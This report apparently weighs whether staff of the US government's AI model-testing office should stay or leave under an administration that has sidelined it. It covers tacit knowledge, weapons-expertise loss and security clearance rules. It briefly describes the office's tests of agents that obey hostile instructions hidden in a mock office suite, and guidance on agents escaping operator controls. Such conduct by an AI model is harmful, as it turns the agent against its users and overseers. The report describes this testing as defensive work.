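# Preserving government AI safety expertise under a hostile administration: staying in office or building capacity outside

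## The US office that tests AI models, and the choice its staff face

A few governments employ small technical teams that test the most capable AI models, called frontier models, and advise officials on how people could misuse them. The US team is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It was called the AI Safety Institute from 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. President Donald Trump's administration has kept the office (the Center) open, but it has rewritten the mission and given the staff little part in the main decisions about frontier models.

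The office's staff can stay and try to preserve its expertise inside the government, or they can leave and build that expertise elsewhere for a later government to use. Which choice lets a later government resume testing models sooner depends on what the expertise consists of and how much of it staff can take with them.

### What the Center tests, and why a government would want its own testers

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In a slide presentation of March 2026, NIST (2026) listed four kinds at the Center:

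- automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics;
- tests for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon;
- quick assessments of new Chinese models;
- tests of how easily an attacker can turn an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, against its user.

The agent tests required a lot of engineering. The Center's staff built a copy of the Google Workspace office software from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They use this mock office to see whether an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads. They also built a program that looks for strong attacks by evolutionary search, which tries many attacks, keeps the ones that work best, varies them and tries again. The program measures how much effort it takes to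 break each model. According to NIST, fixed security tests often overestimate how well a model holds up against an attacker who adapts.

Running a test also takes skill. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has estimated the cost of the Center's work, points out that evaluators must try different software set-ups around a model to see its full ability. They then comb through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem or reached the answer by brute force.

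IFP argues for doing this work inside government because AI companies keep much of what they know about their models secret from competitors, and officials cannot learn from public sources whether a new model helps someone build a biological weapon or whether a foreign model contains a hidden backdoor. IFP's main example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that, along with a rival from OpenAI, was much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks without human help. The White House assembled a task force in the days after its release, but weeks later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model. The Center already existed at the time, so the episode is better evidence that the government was unprepared than that a larger Center would have prepared it.

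Independence is the other reason. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a news report of November 2026, makes a comparison with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. AI companies hire outside firms to vet their safety practices, but they can limit those firms' access and disregard their findings. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked AP what role remains for government testers if the companies are encouraged to test themselves or hire others. IFP would assign few government staff to tests of general ability, conceding that industry already excels at them. The case for government testers is strongest for weapons-related tests, where the relevant knowledge is held by the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

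### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

President Joe Biden's administration founded the office in November 2023, following his executive order on AI. NIST (2024) described its purpose as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced AI systems. Trump revoked Biden's order within a week of returning to the presidency in January 2025. The office continued under its original name until 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it a new list of tasks.

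Reporters read that announcement in two ways. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* called it a sharp departure from Biden's policy. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the office's primary role was "more or less the same", since it would go on evaluating models and being industry's main contact in government. Both readings are right, because the methods continued while the purpose moved towards American competitiveness. The Center was now to look for backdoors and covert influence in foreign models, and to guard against foreign regulation of American technology. For anyone who hopes to revive the earlier mission, the continuity of method matters more than the name, because a team that still tests models for cyber and biological risks is practising most of the work a later government would ask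 it to do.

The second renaming came from an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order keeps the government's existing definition of AI, as Space.com reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026), so the new term covers the same technology. By the following day, NIST had retitled its web page on AI *Super intelligence*. The task list on the Center's NIST page, now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, follows the June 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

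### Money, staff and powers

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the Center in fiscal year 2026. The Center also has a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects in federal agencies. IFP adds half of the loan to the appropriation to get $15 million a year.

This bookkeeping explains why published comparisons with Britain differ. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's counterpart to the Center, has almost six times the Center's funding. AP wrote that the Center gets about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer counted $15 million for the Center and AP counted $10 million, so both comparisons imply an AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The $10 million figure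 is safer for December 2026, because the loan covered a period that ended with the fiscal year on 30 September. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, and some members want to write the Center into law.

AISI also has more than three times the Center's staff, according to Transformer. As a rough guide to what the American budget can buy, IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people, before any spending on computing power. The gap is even wider relative to the size of each government. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of the national budget that Britain spends on AISI.

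Neither office can compel a company to do anything. AISI still appears to have more influence in its government than the Center has in its own, partly because AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer also reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the Center found. This comparison may slightly understate the Center's findings, because the Center shares its results with companies in confidence and they may not appear in public documents.

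The Center depends on voluntary agreements for access to models. Under its memoranda of understanding with frontier companies, as NIST describes them, staff can examine a model before and after its release. The companies also waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break a model's safeguards, which ordinary users may not do. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the Center in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Other agreements, with universities and with evaluation groups such as METR and SecureBio, give it access to private test sets. The Center also chairs a taskforce on AI and national security that includes the Departments of War, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. These arrangements give the Center contacts and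 information, but no one in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to act on its findings.

### In what sense the administration is hostile

In this report, a hostile administration is one whose leaders oppose, sideline or redirect an office's mission. The term describes how they treat that office and is not a judgment of the government as a whole. The Trump administration redirected the Center in June 2025, and a year later Transformer described it as both "sidelined" and not under threat.

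The clearest example is the 2026 decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department, the Center's parent, formally made the decision, but Transformer traces it to a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline and to have had little effect on the outcome.

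Other agencies have taken over work that the Center might have expected to do. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). Under the order, the NSA, CISA and the Treasury are to devise a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, and the NSA will run it, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. The Center's mandate covers unclassified evaluations. Also in 2026, the White House removed a new director of the Center after four days, the administration stopped the Center from publishing its model assessments, and officials there were asked to report informally to the White House.

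However, there is a fair amount of evidence that the administration wants the office to exist. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 names NIST in more than 25 recommended actions, several of which fall to the Center, and the request for $27 million would nearly triple the appropriation. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes the Center as having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that in October 2026 the Center, with the NSA and CISA, issued guidance on what developers should do when an AI agent escapes its operator's controls during training or testing.

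Most of the technical staff were still there in the summer. Transformer's sources said testing and research continued, and the head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. AP reported in November that some staff had since left the Center, without saying how many, and that it had no permanent leader, with the head of NIST standing in.

The administration has given reasons for changing course. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) argued that the country must act decisively to keep its lead in AI, for the sake of its economy and security, and that American systems must be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". When Lutnick renamed the office, he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The White House's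 *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet published in June, called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". The administration objects to regulation and to what it regards as political content in AI policy. Neither objection rules out testing whether a model can help build a weapon, which is why so much of the Center's technical work has continued.

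### Staying, leaving, and what has to survive

The staff who face this choice are mainly career officials, civil servants hired on merit who normally keep their jobs when the administration changes. An administration chooses its own political appointees, and they normally leave when it does.

Staff who stay continue testing models within the mission that the current leaders set, while maintaining files and contacts and training newcomers. Staff who leave help build parallel capacity, meaning people and tools outside the national government that can do part of the same work. The main destinations are AI companies, independent evaluators, think tanks and state governments. Some members of a team can stay while others leave, and someone who leaves in 2026 may return under another president.

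One way to compare staying in office with building capacity outside is restoration time, the time from a change of government to the first evaluation that officials can use in a decision. That evaluation requires four things.

- Skills. Part of this is tacit knowledge, which people have never written down and pass on by working together, such as a feel for when a model has cheated on a test.
- Security clearances, the formal decisions that let a person receive classified information. They matter most for tests that touch on weapons and cyberattacks.
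- Posts with legal authority. Somebody must hold a funded government job with the right to sign agreements with companies and to put results before the people who decide. The Center is weak here already, since no statute sets out its tasks.
- Access to models, above all before release, on terms that allow testers to attack the safeguards.

When officials resign, they take their skills with them, but their posts and the access granted under the Center's agreements stay with the government. To regain access, they need a new employer with its own arrangements. A later government needs skills, posts, access and clearances, so restoration takes as long as the slowest of these takes to return. A new administration could recruit excellent testers from an outside group and still have to wait for their clearances, or it could inherit an office with every post and agreement intact but nobody who knows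 how to run the tests.

### The calendar

The new Congress that convenes in January 2027 can change the Center's budget and legal standing, but the president can veto its bills and his appointees will still run the Commerce Department. A new president would not normally take office until 20 January 2029, just over two years after December 2026. Until then, staff must either work under the present leadership or leave and keep their skills current elsewhere.

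Demand for the expertise could return sooner, under the present administration. In autumn 2026 Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advancing AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Its recommendations are therefore due in early 2027, unless the White House extends the work. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that a frightening incident could bring a lot of interest in "suddenly beefing up CAISI". If the administration did want the capacity back, it would turn first to the staff who had stayed.

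## What is lost when a technical team is dissolved

A government that closes a testing office keeps its files, but a later government may not be able to resume testing by hiring capable people and giving them the archive. Studies of laboratories suggest that this often fails when the work is difficult, because the files leave out things that people learn only by doing the work or by watching someone who can. If the same is true of AI testing, it matters whether the old staff stay or leave.

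### Skills that written instructions leave out

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie of the University of Edinburgh, who define its opposite, explicit knowledge, as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols and therefore copy and send to strangers. Their example of tacit knowledge, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, is riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, but few can explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a list of instructions.

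In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in early 1970. It was fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed staff at the British laboratories and at the North American ones that had passed the technique on. He found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already knew how, or had taken in people from it.

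One reason is that the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. Another laboratory tried to do this and found it impossible. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimated that a conversation between the British laboratories would have saved about six months and £2,000.

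He accepted that a good laboratory might reinvent the device without contact. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. Losing tacit knowledge therefore delays a capable group, and the length of the delay depends on how much related skill the group already has.

Collins's later case is closer to testing AI models, because the scientists were trying to reproduce a measurement. Russian researchers had measured the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. Western researchers tried for some years to repeat the result and succeeded only in the summer of 1999, about 20 years after the Russian measurement. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to skills that had not passed between the groups. Because a failed measurement still produces a number, it is also harder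 to recognise than a failed laser.

### Nuclear weapons designers

MacKenzie and Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They argued that if designers stopped practising and no new generation learned from them, governments would lose part of the ability to make the weapons and would have to repeat much of the original learning.

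The first Soviet bomb is one piece of evidence. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists set out to copy it and still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Some of that time was spent producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to missing skills alone.

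The other evidence comes from interviews with nuclear weapon designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. They simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but they relied on experience to judge when a simulation was wrong. One designer tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook and gave up. Newcomers took about five years to become useful, and they learned by taking their results to senior colleagues who had seen real tests. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

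In 1958 the United States stopped nuclear tests for three years, and towards the end some senior staff left the weapons laboratories. Designers recalled that their colleagues came to trust the simulations more during the pause, and one said that people began "to lose touch with reality". When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. The remaining staff had become more confident even though they were less able to tell when their tools were wrong.

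MacKenzie gives three reasons not to exaggerate the loss. People who know that a weapon is possible will search harder for a way to build it. They can borrow skills from related fields, such as industrial work with explosives. They might also settle for a much cruder design. One can add a fourth reason, which is that the main witnesses were weapons designers, who had a professional interest in being hard to replace.

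### Fogbank

The US government once lost the expertise to make Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 warhead carried on the Navy's Trident II missiles, and had to learn it again. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's warheads, needed more of the material. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains what happened.

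The government made Fogbank, a material used in the W76 nuclear warhead, in the 1980s and kept few records of the process. Production stopped in the 1990s, and the government later dismantled all the facilities except a small pilot plant. When the NNSA began its programme to refurbish the W76 in 2000, almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left.

The NNSA recognised the risk and planned for it. A new factory would open in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process before full production. In the meantime, staff would experiment at the pilot plant, and the agency would consider a substitute material. None of this went as planned:

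- The NNSA dropped the substitute early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.
- It used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, then moved the money to other weapons and resumed the work only in 2004.
- It opened the new factory about a year late, which halved the time for practice.
- In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort named Code Blue failed to solve them in time.

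The first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007 but wasn't finished until September 2008. The problems cost $69 million. The NNSA spent $22 million fixing production and $23 million developing a substitute after all. The other $24 million, more than a third of the total, kept the warhead assembly plant on standby and maintained its technicians' skills.

GAO puts most of the blame on management, and points out that the factory's one-year delay almost exactly matched the programme's. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research and advocacy group, argued that the case shows mismanagement, not a lack of expertise at the NNSA. But the NNSA had lost the knowledge, so it needed two years of practice, and bad management left it only one. The loss was also temporary. In answers published by the Center, the NNSA said that it had solved all the problems and that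 the new material was at least as good as the old.

Better records might not have been enough. According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history website, the original Fogbank contained an important impurity that modern cleaning processes removed from the ingredients, and its first makers did not know the impurity mattered. The website is a weak source for a technical claim, but Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which comments on a 2009 Los Alamos article, also gives an impurity as the explanation. If this is right, the first makers could not have recorded the impurity's importance. Workers at a factory that had kept running would probably have noticed the problem soon after the cleaning process changed.

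### When a new party replaces the staff

The Fogbank experts left mostly through retirement and the closure of a factory. The best measurements of what happens when people are forced out for political reasons come from Brazilian schools. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) examines towns where a new party won the mayor's office.

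The researchers compared towns where the governing party narrowly lost with towns where it narrowly won. When a few votes decide an election, the result is close to chance, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be similar. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. A simple comparison of towns would be misleading, because voters may remove a party when services are already getting worse.

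In a working version of their paper covering the 2008 and 2012 elections, Akhtari and colleagues found that a change of party raised the replacement rate within a year by 28 percentage points for headmasters and 11 points for teachers. Pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, a drop about a third the size of the gain from some of the most successful education measures, such as smaller classes. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), a replication, reproduced the main results with minor computational differences.

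Schools outside the mayor's control in the same towns had no such fall in scores and no extra turnover, so a local recession or a rise in crime is an unlikely cause. Education spending did not fall, and it made no difference whether the new party was on the left or the right. The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers less education, but this accounted for only part of the drop. Staff in the affected schools also reported less training and less collaboration. Some of the damage probably came from breaking up groups used to working together.

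The size of this effect does not carry over to a US testing office. Politicians appoint about 60 percent of the headmasters in Brazil's municipal schools, while American career officials have much more job protection. Akhtari and colleagues cite research that found no effect on crime rates when a new party took over an American mayor's office, as one would expect where politicians have less control over staff. A Brazilian mayor can also recruit from a large supply of teachers, but far fewer people can test a frontier model for weapons-related abilities.

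The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over when an American office loses many people at once. This happened to the Economic Research Service when the Agriculture Department moved it out of Washington in 2019, and to 18F, a federal software team whose closure in 2025 left projects unfinished.

### What AI testers can write down

Much of what the Center's staff have made is easy to store. They can save test questions, scoring rules, results and step-by-step protocols. They can also save software, such as their copy of Google Workspace and their program for finding strong attacks. Competent newcomers could use most of this after some training.

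The ability to draw out everything a model can do is harder to store. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results on the ARC Prize Foundation's test of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. In a test for dangerous abilities, a gap of that size could lead officials to approve a model they should have stopped. A team can save a good set-up as code, but the next model may need a different one, and testers have to judge whether a low score reflects the model or their own lack of effort.

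Spotting a faulty test also depends partly on tacit knowledge. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of software problems that human reviewers had already checked. OpenAI examined 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A team can leave its successors a checklist of known faults, but the auditors found these faults because they suspected that some of the models' failures were not real, and that kind of suspicion comes from having read many results.

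A file can preserve the names and telephone numbers of a team's contacts at AI companies, but not their willingness to help. The laboratories in Collins's study almost never refused a visitor, yet some scientists answered only the questions they were asked. The most helpful British laboratory was a government one, which was so far ahead that it had little to lose by sharing. The universities competed with each other and were more guarded. Something similar could happen if the Center's testers scattered among rival companies, which might not want them to teach a later government's recruits everything they knew.

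### How fast the knowledge ages

Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that the expertise is worth preserving, because AI changes so quickly that a tester's knowledge from 2026 might be useless by 2029. In that case neither staying nor leaving would preserve much of value, and a new administration should hire whoever was up to date.

For test sets, this objection is largely correct. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, a model scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

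The independent evaluator METR has a similar problem with its own tests, which measure the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of its tasks were hard enough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months. If that continued from December 2026 to January 2029, models would complete tasks about 75 times as long. Even if the trend slowed a great deal, the 2026 tests would still be too easy.

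Other knowledge lasts longer. A new model does not change the steps in making a biological weapon, so a biologist who knows which steps are difficult still knows what to test for. The ways a test can mislead also stay the same. The following is a rough judgement of what a tester who stopped work in December 2026 would find on returning in January 2029.

| Knowledge | Can files hold it? | Condition in January 2029 |
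|---|---|---|
| Test questions and past scores | Yes | Mostly too easy, but useful for comparing new models with old ones |
| Testing software | Yes | Needs substantial changes for new models and tools |
| What a weapons-related test should cover | Largely | Mostly sound |
| How to spot a faulty test | Partly | Mostly sound, though with new kinds of fault to learn |
| How to draw out a model's full ability | Only for past models | Out of date in its details |
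| Working relationships with companies | Names only | Weaker, as people change jobs |

The fast-ageing items are a problem mainly for people who stop testing. Testers who keep working replace their old tests as models outgrow them, and so practise the skill that a government would need in 2029. Regular access to new models matters more for this than who employs them. An official who stayed at the Center but no longer tested frontier models would fall behind a former colleague who tested them elsewhere. That official might also come to trust old methods too much, like the weapons designers during the test pause.

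Nobody appears to have measured how long an out-of-practice tester needs to catch up. It probably takes less than the five years that nuclear designers needed to become useful, because much of current AI evaluation practice is only a few years old. A returning tester would also start with the knowledge that goes out of date more slowly, which a newcomer lacks.

Some of a team's knowledge can be written down, and preserving it takes little effort if staff do so before they leave. They can record which tests failed and why, which set-ups they tried on each model, and how they decided a result was reliable. Fogbank's makers kept few records even of what they did know. To pass on what can't be written down, a departing tester needs to work alongside a successor on several real evaluations, which is possible only if the office hires the successor before the tester leaves.

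## Security clearances and access to classified testing

An official who resigns from the Center keeps their skills, at least for a while, but loses access to classified information on their last day. Some tests of AI models depend on that access, because only people with a clearance may see the correct answers. How long a later government would need to restore its testing capacity depends on how quickly former staff can get their access back and how many useful tests require it.

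### Why some tests involve secrets

Anyone who tests whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon has to know whether its answers are right. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so a model's correct answer could be classified. A tester without a clearance can see that an answer is detailed but can't check whether the design would work, and an expert who told them would be breaking the law. The questions are sensitive too, because a good set shows which steps are hard.

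Cyber tests raise a similar problem. The NSA breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, and it knows of software flaws and methods of attack that it has not made public. Its staff can compare a model with the best government hackers, while outsiders can compare it only with attacks they know about. Biology is more open because scientists publish most of the relevant research. The secrets mainly concern foreign weapons programmes and weak points in the country's defences.

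The Energy Department holds the nuclear information, through the NNSA and the national laboratories. The Center brings such agencies together as chair of the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, members were to develop new tests and carry out joint risk assessments on subjects from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities. The Energy Department brought in ten of its laboratories, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, as PNNL (2024) announced. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

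People outside the Center therefore hold most of the classified knowledge. If every tester at the Center resigned, the weapons scientists and the NSA's hackers would still have their jobs and clearances. A later administration would need to find people who know how to test AI models and get them working with those experts.

The experts can also turn some of what they know into tools for people without clearances. In 2025 Anthropic described a filter it had built with the NNSA to recognise dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. The agency wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, which used it to build the filter.

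### How someone gets a clearance

The two main levels are Secret and Top Secret. For nuclear information there are separate clearances called L and Q. L requires the same level of background check as Secret, and Q the same level as Top Secret. The process has six steps:

1. An employer asks for the clearance, because nobody can apply for their own. A private employer needs a facility clearance, which covers the organisation itself. It can't apply for that alone either, according to Jones, in *Sitting in LOJ?*, a guide for people returning to cleared work. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it.
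2. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire and names three people who between them have known the applicant well for at least the past seven years.
3. Investigators check the answers against police, financial and other records, and interview people where necessary. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work.
4. Officials called adjudicators decide whether to trust the applicant. They weigh the whole of a person's history under 13 guidelines. Money problems sink more clearances than anything else, according to Jones, in *The 24-Month Clock*.
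5. The agency that owns the information grants access to it. Someone with a Top Secret clearance may see only what the job requires, and many intelligence and weapons programmes require a separate approval.
6. The employer provides a secure place to work. The most sensitive intelligence has to stay in specially approved rooms. To test a frontier model there, an agency also needs approved computers and a company willing to let the model run on them.

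### How long it takes

The Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials, oversees a reform of federal vetting called Trusted Workforce 2.0. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives the latest official vetting times, measured from the first form to the decision. In the first three months of 2026, vetting took an average of 85 days at the Secret level and 148 days at the Top Secret level. The council projected 82 and 146 days for the next quarter, against goals of 40 and 75.

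These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. Defence contractors' staff also wait longer. In recent DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances, they waited 197 days for a first Secret clearance and 243 days for Top Secret, including 126 days for adjudication.

None of these figures is a safe forecast for 2029. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide from the job board ClearedJobs.Net, cites a December 2025 GAO review that found errors in 86 percent of the data agencies supplied on vetting times. DCSA's backlog is also growing, from 98,000 pending investigations in January 2026 to more than 152,000 a few months later, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). A large backlog has caused much longer waits before. According to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0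 Implementation Strategy* (2022), Top Secret investigations alone once took an average of 411 days, before a reform begun in 2018 cut them to 79.

After the main record checks, an agency may make a preliminary decision to let a new employee start work while the investigation continues. The council estimates that about 80 percent of workers can start this way, though only half of agencies sent it data. In the spring of 2026, preliminary decisions for Top Secret jobs took about 24 days.

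Starting work doesn't by itself give anyone access to classified information. *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (ODNI and OPM, 2024) also allows an agency to grant temporary access, known as an interim clearance, before the investigation ends. For contractors' staff, it lasts up to a year unless the government extends it. An interim Secret clearance generally does not cover nuclear weapons information, and an interim Top Secret clearance covers it only up to the Secret level. Someone with an interim clearance could therefore help with many classified cyber tests but would have to wait to join the most sensitive nuclear ones.

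### The two-year limit on returning

Kyzer (2026), in *Could Veterans Soon Have Five Years to Return to Cleared Work*, reported in July that eligibility generally remains current for two years after a person leaves cleared work. According to Jones, if a new cleared employer takes over the person's record within that time, DCSA usually restores eligibility within three business days. After a gap of 24 months or more, the employer has to request a new investigation.

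The legal basis for this 24-month limit is weaker than is often assumed. Jones points out that the federal regulation on contractors' clearances does not mention 24 months. The figure comes from a manual that the regulation replaced in 2021. However, DCSA still instructs security officers to start a new investigation after 24 months, so the limit applies in practice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power, has the same limit in its rules. Its *Reinstatement of access authorization* also requires that the person has stayed with the same employer.

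Trusted Workforce 2.0 would extend the time someone can be away without needing a new investigation. According to ClearanceJobs' *New Vetting Scenarios Designed to Speed Up On-Boarding*, someone away for less than 36 months would fill in a new questionnaire and give fingerprints, and would be reinvestigated only if a problem came up. For absences of 36 months to five years, DCSA would run selected checks.

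The difference is large for staff deciding whether to leave in the winter of 2026–27. The table shows what a former official who had done no cleared work since leaving would need on 20 January 2029.

| Last day in a cleared job | Time away by 20 January 2029 | Under the present limit | Under the planned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 36 months and 20 days | New investigation | Selected checks |
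| 31 December 2026 | 24 months and 20 days | New investigation | New form and fingerprints |
| 20 January 2027 | 24 months | New investigation | New form and fingerprints |
| 30 June 2027 | Nearly 19 months | Simple restoration | New form and fingerprints |

Under the present two-year limit, anyone who leaves before 20 January 2027 will have passed it by the time a new president takes office in 2029. Leaving slightly later would help only if the new administration rehired the person immediately, which is unlikely because the government hires slowly. An official who left in March 2027, for example, would have to be back in a cleared job before the same date in March 2029. Staying until the summer of 2027 would give a new administration several months to make the appointment.

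The longer period may be in force by then. The council's 2022 strategy set a deadline of fiscal year 2024 for agencies to put the new process in place, and ClearanceJobs' *Is My Clearance Still Good* (2024) was already describing a three-year limit as the aim of official policy. ClearanceJobs now gives fiscal year 2027 as the projected date for the computer system that the change requires. DCSA will still offer the old investigations that year and will open the new ones only to early adopters. The council wants every agency that conducts investigations to offer the new ones by September 2027.

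Fiscal year 2027 ends nearly sixteen months before the next inauguration, so the reform could slip by another year and still arrive in time. But it is already about three years late, and it would help people who left before it took effect only if officials applied it to them. A tester who resigns in December 2026 should probably plan on the two-year limit, even though the longer one may end up applying.

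### Keeping a clearance alive outside government

The two-year clock runs only while a person is out of cleared work. A former official can stop it by joining an employer that has a facility clearance and expects them to need access to classified information. According to DCSA's *Management of the Defense Information System for Security (DISS)*, the contractor takes over the employee's record and keeps them enrolled in continuous vetting, which automatically checks criminal, financial and other records. The employee takes refresher training every year and, as DCSA (2026) announced in May, updates the security questionnaire every five years without a full reinvestigation.

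The company can keep the employee's eligibility current through periods without classified work if it reasonably expects them to need access again while working there. The company makes that judgement itself, and there is no fixed time limit. A tester could spend most of 2027 and 2028 on unclassified work at such a company and still be ready for a classified post in January 2029.

These rules favour people who already have clearances. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Policy on Submittal of Applications* forbids companies from requesting clearances simply to build a "bench of cleared employees". For staff who seek new business, it limits requests to two people or 2 percent of the clearances a contract requires, whichever is more. DCSA does not consider keeping on people whose eligibility is already current to be stockpiling. An AI company with a facility clearance can therefore preserve a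 former official's clearance much more easily than it can obtain one for a talented newcomer.

A national laboratory is probably the best place to keep a clearance useful. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, so staff there can keep their eligibility and work on classified tests alongside weapons experts. An AI company may be able to keep the clearance current, but only if it has or can get a sponsor for its own facility clearance. Most think tanks have no such clearance. State governments have few cleared staff, so a tester who joined one would usually be using up the time left before their eligibility lapses.

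A former official does not have to spend the whole period in cleared work. Someone who left the Center in December 2026 could spend eighteen months at a think tank, take a cleared job in the summer of 2028 and have current eligibility at the inauguration. A cleared contractor can also sponsor a consultant if the work actually requires access. Military reservists with clearances may not face a gap, because they keep a cleared role after leaving their civilian jobs.

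Even if an official has done cleared work without a break, a new agency may decline to rely on an investigation more than seven years old. An official first investigated on joining the AI Safety Institute in 2024 would reach that limit in 2031.

### When an administration takes the clearance away

Leaving a job does not count against a person's eligibility for a clearance. Jones notes that the government treats a resignation or layoff as an administrative matter, but a denial or revocation makes a person ineligible for at least a year. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has revoked the clearances of people it accuses of political misconduct.

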